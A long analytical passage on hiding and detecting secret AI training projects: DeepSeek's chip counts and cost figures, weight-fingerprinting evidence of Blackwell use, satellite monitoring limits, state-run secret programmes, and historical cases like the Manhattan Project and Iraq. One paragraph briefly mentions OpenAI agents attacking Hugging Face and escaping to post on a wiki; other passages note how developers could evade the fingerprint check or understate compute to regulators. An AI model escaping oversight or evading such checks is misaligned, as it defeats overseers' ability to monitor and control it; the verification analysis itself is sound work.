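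The fourth claim came from an unnamed senior Trump administration official, who said on 23 February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, according to a Reuters story carried by Telegraph India as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwells in China. The official said the chips were "likely" at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель* cites reports from December 2025 that smugglers had taken Blackwell servers apart before delivering them to the company.

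| Claim | Type of source | What it measures | DeepSeek's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s and $5.6 million | The company's technical report | One final training run | Its own figure |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips | Industry analysts (Patel and colleagues) | All the Hopper chips it can use, shared with High-Flyer | None in the article |
| At least 60,000 Nvidia chips | House committee, citing SemiAnalysis | The same stock plus 10,000 A100s | None known |
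| Blackwells, "likely" in Inner Mongolia | Unnamed US official, speaking to Reuters | Type and place of the chips, without a number | Did not respond to Reuters |

### The cost of one run and the size of a company

All four claims could be true. At DeepSeek's own rate, 2,048 chips would finish the V3 run in about 57 days. A company with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's final run would use about 0.6% of that. The rest could go to experiments, other models, answering users' questions and High-Flyer's trading.

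The technical report says plainly that its $5.576 million excludes earlier research and test runs, which can be expensive. Patel and colleagues say that a team spent several months on one of DeepSeek's main inventions, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the hardware, because it is an assumed rent for the chips. The company had about 150 employees and allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million.

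But many readers took the published figure as the full cost of building V3 from scratch, and compared it with the billions that American companies raise. Patel and colleagues compared this to quoting the price of one component as the cost of the whole product. If their estimate of $1.6 billion in server spending is right, DeepSeek spent nearly 300 times the published figure on servers. DeepSeek had given an accurate number and stated its limits, but the public still greatly underestimated the company's size.

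There is no good evidence that DeepSeek intended this. DeepSeek stated the exclusion in the same paragraph as the total. Patel and colleagues are more suspicious of the paper on R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, because it gives no compute figure. They think DeepSeek left the figure out because it would have shown that the company had more chips than people believed. This is a guess about motive, and many developers publish nothing about their compute.

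A company that did want to look small could copy the method. Larkfield could publish the true cost of its cheapest successful run, say nothing about its other chips, and let journalists conclude that it was small. A regulator that asked only about individual runs would get honest answers but still not know how much computing Larkfield could do next year. It would also need to ask about Larkfield's total stock of chips.

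### Hardware traces in V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its introduction has no cost table like the one in the V3 paper, and its table of contents lists no section on the computing cluster.

The published figures still allow an estimate of the compute. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the first phase of training, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and combined their skills in a single model. Under the EU's cumulative rule, at least part of that work would probably count too, so the total may well be above the threshold.

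On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence about the hardware in the Unemployment Labs report *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He looked for traces of the chip in the models' published parameters.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a single starting number, called the seed, and the chip's processing units share the work. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which the first of 48 units fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with only 40 units it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The pattern therefore depends on how many units the chip has. Training changes most of these numbers, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

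DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that would reproduce the surviving numbers. The numbers in V4-Flash, the smaller model, matched a chip with 148 processing units, and those in V4-Pro matched one with 152. Two groups of Blackwell chips have these unit counts. He then ran V4-Flash's seed on a real Blackwell chip, which reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers exactly. An older H100 could not reproduce those rows, though it reproduced the surviving numbers in V3. The method's results also agreed with the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed.

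This is strong evidence for V4-Flash and somewhat weaker for V4-Pro. An AMD chip with about half its units switched off could produce the same patterns. DePue has ruled this out for V4-Flash but considers it only very unlikely for V4-Pro. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but he did not name them. In mid-November the public code still lacked the V4-Pro data, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

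The pattern shows which chip produced the starting numbers, but DeepSeek could have moved the model to other hardware before training it, although that seems odd without a reason. If DeepSeek also used Blackwells for the training, DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them for two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

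Some reports about V4 and Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, concern later work by other people, so they are not evidence of which chips DeepSeek used. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes further training of the finished model on 1,000 Ascend chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) appears to cover the same project.

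DePue's result makes the American official's claim about Blackwells more credible because it comes from files that anyone can download, not from secret intelligence. But the official also said that the chips were in China, which the files can't confirm. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* points out that Chinese companies can use data centres abroad, and renting chips there was generally legal when DeepSeek trained V4. Whether anyone broke the export rules therefore depends largely on where the chips were, and the public has little more than an official's word for that.

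The official had also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from the model. If DeepSeek tried, it missed this one. Now that DePue has explained how the method works, the next developer could easily avoid leaving this sign by generating the starting numbers on an older chip. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which a covert project would be unlikely to publish.

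### What satellite images add

Satellite images would probably not have revealed the computers behind either model. At the 1.3 kW per chip used earlier, 2,048 H800s draw about 2.7 MW. Blackwells use more power, but even at twice as much per chip, 2,500 would draw only 6.5 MW. Joshua Clymer's program missed all four data centres below 10 MW. Either cluster could also have been one room in a much larger data centre.

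The 50,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would need about 65 MW, a power demand that is easier to detect if the chips are all in one place. Patel and colleagues believed they were spread across more than one site, so an analyst would have to find each site, learn which company used it and add up the chips.

Images are much better for following construction at a site that analysts already know about. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August part of the building still had no steel. The company may have meant something different by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its press release would have thought construction was months further along than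 it was.

A finished site's computing capacity is harder to work out from images. Epoch AI's data-centre hub used the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus in Memphis to estimate a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, or roughly 150,000 to 385,000 H100s. The published figure is 300 MW. Analysts can count the cooling towers but can't see how fast the fans are turning, and the Federation notes that some Amazon data centres may show no clear signs of cooling.

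In the United States, permits and other public documents help to narrow the range. The hub combines them with its images and with companies' own statements. In Memphis, the local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image and published their capacities, 8 MW and 150 MW. A later image showed a third, about as large as the 150 MW one. An analyst could infer that its capacity was similar, but only because the utility had published figures for the first two. The utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site supported this inference.

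### Looking at China without the permits

Where permits are not public, outsiders lose a source for a data centre's power figure and may also lose a clue to its location. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images alone are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many look like other large buildings. It still recommends using images for less open countries such as China, where other evidence is scarce. That scarcity also makes analysts less likely to notice when they have misread an image.

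Public data on China's data centres is poor. The Federation describes Epoch AI's hub as tracking construction within the United States. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports for data centres elsewhere and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries. They warn that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects and that the gaps are especially large for China. In their data, projects operated by Chinese companies account for about 0% of the investment reported as AI-related. That can't be close to the truth, and Richardson and colleagues say their figures probably understate what Chinese companies operate. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so the newest sites are missing too.

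Nobody can reliably quantify the error in estimates for China. Analysts could check their estimate for Colossus against a published capacity. To do the same for China, they would need true figures for a representative sample of Chinese sites, and they would need a complete list to know how many sites they had missed. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI's catalogue gives locations for only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, which suggests that the gap in coverage is large. It is probably larger for China than for the United States.

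American intelligence agencies may have better images than the public has, or may have an informant at DeepSeek, but the official who named Inner Mongolia gave outsiders no way to judge the claim.

### Which building DeepSeek used

DeepSeek's plans for Inner Mongolia could easily confuse outsiders looking for V4's chips. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in August that the company planned a 1 GW campus at Ulanqab, about 350 km from Beijing. A month later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre it was building in the region.

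Finding that construction site on an image would not confirm the American official's claim, because V4 came out in April and DeepSeek was still building in September. If the Blackwells are in Inner Mongolia, they may be in an older and much smaller building, perhaps one that belongs to another company. An outsider would need something like delivery papers, computer logs or an employee's account to connect a building with V4, and no such evidence is public.

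*DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei chips as the main hardware for its next model. If it does, Nvidia's sales records would reveal less about the company, and DePue's search for Nvidia patterns would probably find nothing, as happened with a model that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained on other chips. A gigawatt campus would still be far too large to hide from satellites, and images could show when it is finished and roughly how much power it can use.

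## State-run secret projects in China and the United States today

Huawei's AI chips lag behind Nvidia's partly because Chinese companies can't buy the machines that make the most advanced chips. The Chinese government has been trying to build such a machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) made the project public that December, and its sources compared it to the Manhattan Project. American agencies are also acquiring secret computers for AI, but their suppliers announce the deals in press releases. Neither government is known to be hiding a frontier training run. Still, the two cases illustrate what a state can do for a secret project that a company can't.

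### A chip-making machine in Shenzhen

The machine prints circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer lines than older equipment can draw. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma that gives off the light, which mirrors then focus. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial manufacturer, and each machine costs around $250 million. Export controls forbid sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold a machine there.

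A Chinese version would affect concealment as well as chip supply. Much of what outsiders know about China's AI chips comes from foreign records, such as Nvidia's sales figures and Malaysian customs data. Chips that China made entirely with its own equipment would leave no such records.

According to Reuters, the Chinese government runs the project as part of a national chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of President Xi Jinping. Huawei coordinates the companies and state research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it. Former ASML engineers built the prototype. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who also had aliases, and he was instructed to use their false names at work. Nobody outside the laboratory was supposed to know what the team was building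 or that its members were there.

Huawei kept its chip teams apart so that each knew little about the others' work. Team members often slept on site during the working week, and those with the most sensitive tasks had limited use of their phones.

The team finished the prototype in early 2025, so a working machine stayed out of public view for most of a year. It is less clear how long the whole project stayed secret. The prototype resulted from a six-year drive for self-sufficiency in chips, but the drive's goals were public and the secret part may have started later.

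Reuters learned about the machine from two people with knowledge of the project, and other sources confirmed details such as the false identity cards. It also used patent filings, recruitment policies and auction listings for old ASML equipment. Reuters does not seem to have used satellite images, which would probably have helped little because the machine fits on one factory floor.

It is not public whether Western intelligence services knew earlier. Dutch intelligence had warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, so it at least knew of the method. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes one China watcher calling the case a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. But many of the recruits had recently retired from ASML, and European privacy law limits the company's ability to track former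 staff.

### What is still unconfirmed

Most of this account still depends on anonymous sources. Chinese authorities and Huawei did not answer Reuters' questions, and no outside expert is known to have examined the machine. The sources said the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype "with no chips". In October, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed to international media that China was developing its own EUV equipment, but he gave no date for a finished machine.

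The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Outsiders expect it to take much longer. In Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, an executive at Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, calls 15 years a "reasonable assumption", though he says Chinese progress is hard to quantify. Infobae's *Un experto aseguró que China está 15 años atrasada en la tecnología* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that China was about where ASML had been in 2004.

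These estimates are compatible with the Reuters story. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019. A country at ASML's 2004 level would have a prototype but no chips, and at ASML's pace it would need another 15 years. China may be faster because it can copy a proven design. The patents may also understate its progress, since people running a secret project have good reason not to patent their best ideas.

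Some of the work is public, though. A former ASML department head now leads a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a company that exhibited its light source at a Shanghai trade fair but did not switch it on.

In 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised a different suspicion with ASML, that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML replied that it knows where all 340 EUV machines it has built are and that none is in China, according to *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, by Jacobs, reports that American officials said they had evidence that ASML had shipped related equipment there. The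 officials would not show the evidence, and they did not claim to have proof that a complete machine had reached China.

ASML's count is fairly persuasive because its most advanced machines weigh 180 tons, customers can't move one without the company's help, and ASML notices if one goes offline. The count doesn't contradict Reuters, because the Shenzhen team reportedly salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. ASML can track 340 machines much more easily than every part it has sold.

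### Classified AI computing in the United States

On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading developers, announced a plan with the defence contractor Leidos to offer AI cloud services to American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. CoreWeave (2026) plans to run its chips and software in data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, which are secure areas for handling the most sensitive intelligence. Agencies could both train and use models there.

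The programme's suppliers and customers have been announced, but its workloads are secret, so a rival can't tell which models the agencies will train, on what data or with how much compute. The announcement describes intentions without giving the number of chips, the sites or an opening date, and deployment under it is conditional on the agencies' needs and federal funding. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) identifies security clearance, not chip supply, as the main constraint.

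Amazon has similar arrangements. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon opened a cloud service for companies that do classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. In November 2025, Amazon had announced nearly 1.3 GW of new computing capacity for government customers, enough to run about a million H100s at the power per chip used earlier. The figure covers its top-secret, secret and unclassified clouds together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the capacity will be used for secret work.

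The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The deals were made public without their terms. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the records include a contract for OpenAI's tools on classified networks. A companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

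Officials talk openly about which companies they use. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, they shared details of a plan to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Much of this work probably uses models that have already been trained. But if an agency did train a frontier model in such a facility, a foreign service could not tell from overhead images whether the chips were training a model or translating intercepted messages.

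### What a state can supply

Some of the help a state could give a secret AI project is documented in these two cases, and the rest is inferred from what governments can do.

| Kind of help | Chinese prototype | American classified computing |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from permits and disclosure | Reported: secrecy on national-security grounds. Inferred: exemption from permits | Documented: redacted contracts. Inferred: exemption from permits |
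| Power and land | Inferred | Documented, but in the open: federal sites for private AI data centres |
| Cover organisations | Reported: intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. Inferred: that the state set them up | No known case |
| Protected import channels | Reported: export-restricted Japanese parts. Inferred: official protection of the route | Little need, since American companies design the chips |
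| Counterintelligence | Reported: false identities, separated teams, limited phone use | Documented: accredited facilities and cleared staff |
| Criminal penalties for leaks | In Chinese law. Inferred: their use in this project | In American law, with convictions in other fields |

The United States has exempted a secret site from disclosure rules before. In the 1990s, workers at the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of hazardous waste. In 1995 President Bill Clinton exempted the base from any duty under the waste law to disclose classified information about itself. A president could presumably do the same for a data centre, but no such order for an AI site is public. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres and announced their names.

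A company can copy some of these measures. The alleged Supermicro smugglers used an intermediary and false papers, and Larkfield could separate its teams and make everyone sign a non-disclosure agreement. But it couldn't issue an official identity card in a false name or send an employee to prison for talking. Chinese law allows a life sentence for passing state secrets abroad, and the death penalty in the most serious cases. In 2024, a US court sentenced Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who had posted classified documents online, to 15 years in prison.

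A state can also shelter people from foreign courts. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, still operates in Beijing with the Chinese government's support.

### How the domestic regulator drops out

In Memphis the Health Department was reluctant to act against xAI, but it was a separate body with its own legal duties, and residents could appeal its decisions. When the government sponsors a project, an inspector who finds it reports it to superiors who may already know about it. They can tell the inspector that the project is lawful and secret.

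The EU AI Act exempts some of these projects. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. Suppose a member state's defence ministry pays Larkfield to train a model for military planning with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield could argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission, although it would have to for a commercial model trained with that much compute.

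The argument is open to challenge because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the compute threshold applies to models. A ministry that trained the model itself would face less legal risk, since it would not be placing a model on the EU market. If Larkfield later sold a civilian version, the Act would apply to that sale, and the compute from the military phase would probably count towards the total.

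The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security, but the Commission would have to learn about the project before it could challenge the claim. The exclusion also applies only to the AI Act, so the tax office, the electricity supplier and the planning department would keep their usual records unless the ministry made separate arrangements with each.

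### What legislatures can still see

Congress can find out about a secret American project through its control of funding and through reports from the executive branch. The law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. The Pentagon also reports its most secret programmes to the defence committees each year, although it can limit the most sensitive details to a few senior members.

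A large training cluster would be hard to hide in the accounts. At the price Hao Global paid Lenovo, 100,000 H100s would cost about $2.25 billion, or 3% of the $76.5 billion that Congress appropriated for the main intelligence budget in 2024. Committee members would see a purchase of that size if the agency reported it honestly, but the public normally sees only the total.

Committee members who object to a secret program can do little in public. Senator Ron Wyden knew from classified briefings that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could only hint at it until Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013. Committees also need staff who have a clearance and enough technical knowledge to question a training plan.

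China's legislature is a much weaker check. The National People's Congress has never rejected a government budget, and the Shenzhen project falls under a strategy run by a Communist Party commission.

### The costs of state help

A state project usually involves more people than a company's. Suppose that each insider has a 1 in 5,000 chance of talking to a reporter or a foreign service in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of Larkfield's 200 employees talks is

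1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^200 ≈ 4%

For a project with 5,000 people, the yearly chance of a leak is 63%. The figure of 1 in 5,000 is invented, and the threat of prison should lower the real rate. But even if each person were only one-fifth as likely to talk, the larger project would still have an 18% chance of a leak every year. Separating the teams also helps by limiting what any one person can reveal. The Shenzhen project leaked despite this separation, and at least two sources knew the machine's purpose, condition and target date.

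State involvement also attracts closer attention from rivals. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would stop sales of older lithography machines to China and restrict repairs and spare parts for those already there. The Shenzhen report is unlikely to be the only reason, since Chinese companies have also learned to make advanced chips with the older machines. But the Chinese project uses parts from these machines, so tighter controls could slow it. The Dutch government is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff for security risks. In the American case, CoreWeave's announcement gives foreign spies the names of two companies to target.

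Secrecy also weakens outside checks on error. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and independent researchers found the agents' posts on a German wiki. A classified network without an internet connection should prevent that kind of escape, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing whether a model misbehaves in some other way. They can't test the version the military uses. The Pentagon can, but it is also the customer that asked for fewer refusals.

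The Shenzhen project may have a similar problem. Teams that can't share what they learn may repeat one another's mistakes, and engineers who privately expect chips in 2030 may find it hard to tell the government that its 2028 target is wrong.

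## The Manhattan Project, Biopreparat, Iraq and Iran: how secret state programmes came to light

The engineers in Shenzhen are still working on their machine, so outsiders can't yet check most of what Reuters reported about it. Older secret programmes are easier to study because governments have opened archives, senior staff have defected, or inspectors have visited the sites. The American atomic bomb project, the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 are among the best documented. The record on Iran's uranium plants at Natanz and Fordow is thinner, but it gives some idea of how much intelligence services knew before anyone spoke publicly about them.

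### The Manhattan Project

The United States began the Manhattan Project in June 1942, and most Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and workforce with those of the whole American car industry, and puts its cost by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion.

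The largest site, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, used a great deal of electricity to separate the uranium a bomb needs from ordinary uranium. Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, later wrote that Oak Ridge used almost a seventh of all the power generated in the country. *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* checks this against wartime records and rejects it, and Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives a figure of about 1%. The country generated roughly 280 billion kilowatt-hours in 1944, so 1% would be an average of about 300 MW, as much as xAI's Colossus. Much of Oak Ridge's power came from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority.

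The War Department hid the Manhattan Project's money in ordinary budget lines. Patterson (1945), a senior official there, wrote that it came from funds for the Army's engineers and from the heading "Expediting Production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, says Congress approved $800 million under that heading in 1944, when only seven or eight members knew what it was for. A few more probably had some idea, since Patterson says that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session, and that members also heard about it from constituents.

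Some members of Congress were suspicious. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who toured military sites looking for waste, noticed Oak Ridge because officials refused to let him in or say why. Truman, then a senator leading his own inquiry into waste, also asked about the spending, but the war secretary persuaded him to drop it. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, recalled catching one of the members who had been told about the project talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't. Edmondson points out that the reporter had only one source and worked under wartime censorship, so the appeal to patriotism may not have mattered much.

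Secret information still leaked often. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes the project's declassified official history, which records more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The project employed up to 130,000 people and lasted about four years, so a hundred cases is roughly one per 5,000 people a year. This happens to match the rate invented for Larkfield's employees, but it is a poor measure of actual spying, because some suspects were presumably innocent and security officers missed some real spies.

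### Why Germany missed it and the Soviet Union did not

After Germany's defeat, the Allies held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. Most of the scientists didn't believe the news of Hiroshima when they heard it, and Werner Heisenberg suggested that some amateur had bluffed the Americans. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, treats this evidence cautiously because some of the men may have suspected they were being recorded, and Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, hardly spoke.

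He finds better evidence in an FBI memo from February 1945. The FBI was running a radio station that German intelligence believed was its own, and Germany had used it to ask where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from neutrons. Heavy water can help make a reactor work, but the Americans had already built enormous reactors that used carbon instead. Germany also asked nothing about separating uranium. Someone in Germany evidently knew that Americans were doing atomic research but did not know its scale.

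Many people in Germany's spy networks were working for the Allies. The Manhattan Project historian Stan Norris wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the project's head, General Leslie Groves, decided in June 1944 to have captured agents report that a few scientists at a few universities were doing atomic work. Groves thought a small effort would be easier to believe than none. German scientists also assumed they were ahead, so they had little reason to look for a rival programme.

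The Soviet Union did much better. It learned in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb, months before the project officially began, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a bomb. German scientists could have noticed this too.

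Most of the Soviet sources were volunteers who sympathised with communism. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed on secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. None of them knew about the other two, so Soviet officials could compare their reports. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who. The FBI caught several other informants, but OSTI's history estimates that Soviet spying brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was almost identical to one the Americans had tested in 1945.

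The Soviet government knew more about the Manhattan Project than nearly all of Congress did. Separate teams and secret budgets hid the project well from people who had no informant inside it, but worked poorly against Soviet intelligence, which had several.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, and in 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up an organisation, later known as Biopreparat, to develop such weapons on a larger scale than before. Officially it was a civilian pharmaceutical agency. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was the agency's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) puts its staff at several thousand scientists and technicians. Estimates for the whole Soviet programme, including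 the military's own laboratories, reach 65,000 people.

Western governments had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The CIA blamed weapons research. The Soviet government denied this and said the victims had eaten infected meat, an explanation some Western scientists accepted. The CIA was right, as Russia's president later admitted, but an outbreak in one city could not prove that dozens of laboratories existed elsewhere.

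Satellite images would have been little help with this question. An analyst might pick out a fence, a large ventilation system or a bunker at a pharmaceutical plant, but all of these have innocent uses there. The tanks are indoors, and the same ones can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so Western governments had no right to look inside.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. He told British intelligence how large the organisation was and that it was engineering new strains of disease. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, records that Britain quietly shared this with the United States, but that President George Bush did not raise it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their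 summit that December. The Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks earlier, and both men had other urgent business. The Spectator (1993) said that its article was the first in the British press to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected.

A single defector may exaggerate to seem valuable. Pasechnik's account became much more convincing when Alibek, who had held a more senior post, defected in 1992 and confirmed it. But much of the public evidence comes from people in the civilian half of the programme who were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, and Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the programme existed, but much less confident that they know everything it did.

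### Iraq's magnets

Iraq had also signed a treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks such promises, regularly inspected Iraq's reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. From 1982, Iraqi scientists at the same site secretly worked on ways to make material for a bomb. Davis and Kay, who had both inspected Iraq for the UN, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that over ten years the effort involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost between $5 billion and $10 billion.

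Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the lighter atoms needed for a bomb land in a different place from the heavier ones. The Manhattan Project had used this method at Oak Ridge, and much of the information about it was public, but by the 1980s foreign experts considered it too inefficient to bother with. Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report from the time, says that most had expected Iraq to use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that also separate the two kinds of atom. Iraq was working on both methods.

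In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) writes that he had worked out Iraq's interest in electromagnetic uranium enrichment by 1979. He wrote his report on this only in 1995, after inspectors had found the calutrons, so it is hard to know how clear the evidence looked beforehand.

The IAEA's inspectors were at Tuwaitha to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, not to search the other buildings. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no country had given it a reason to request one in Iraq. The magnets, pumps and electronics were ordinary laboratory goods that no export rule covered. Iraq ordered the largest iron parts from Europe as rough castings, in shapes that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. According to exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement*, this way of buying advanced the programme and kept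 it secret.

Foreign intelligence services saw the factory at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, where Iraq had built a complex with a 175 MW substation, enough to power about 135,000 H100s. During the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts listed it as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. A pilot diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. When American bombers destroyed the complex and its twin in northern Iraq, analysts knew that the site was important but still didn't know what it was for.

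### The inspections of 1991

The ceasefire required Iraq to let UN inspectors go anywhere. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found Tarmiya puzzling because the building had far more power than centrifuges or missiles would need. During the visit, an Iraqi defector told Western officials that he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. His account made the layout much easier to understand.

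Observers had meanwhile seen trucks carrying large round objects between sites. On 23 June inspectors photographed boxed equipment through the fence of a military site at Abu Gharaib, but Iraq kept them out until 26 June, and by then the site was empty. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every inspection until 28 June, when inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound at Fallujah. The guards refused to let them in but allowed a few to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks driving out of the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then admitted to the separation programme, though it still denied wanting a bomb.

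In September a team led by Kay found the bomb design papers in central Baghdad. The next day it found personnel and purchasing records in a building across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces kept the team in the car park for four days, and the inspectors eventually took away about 70,000 pages.

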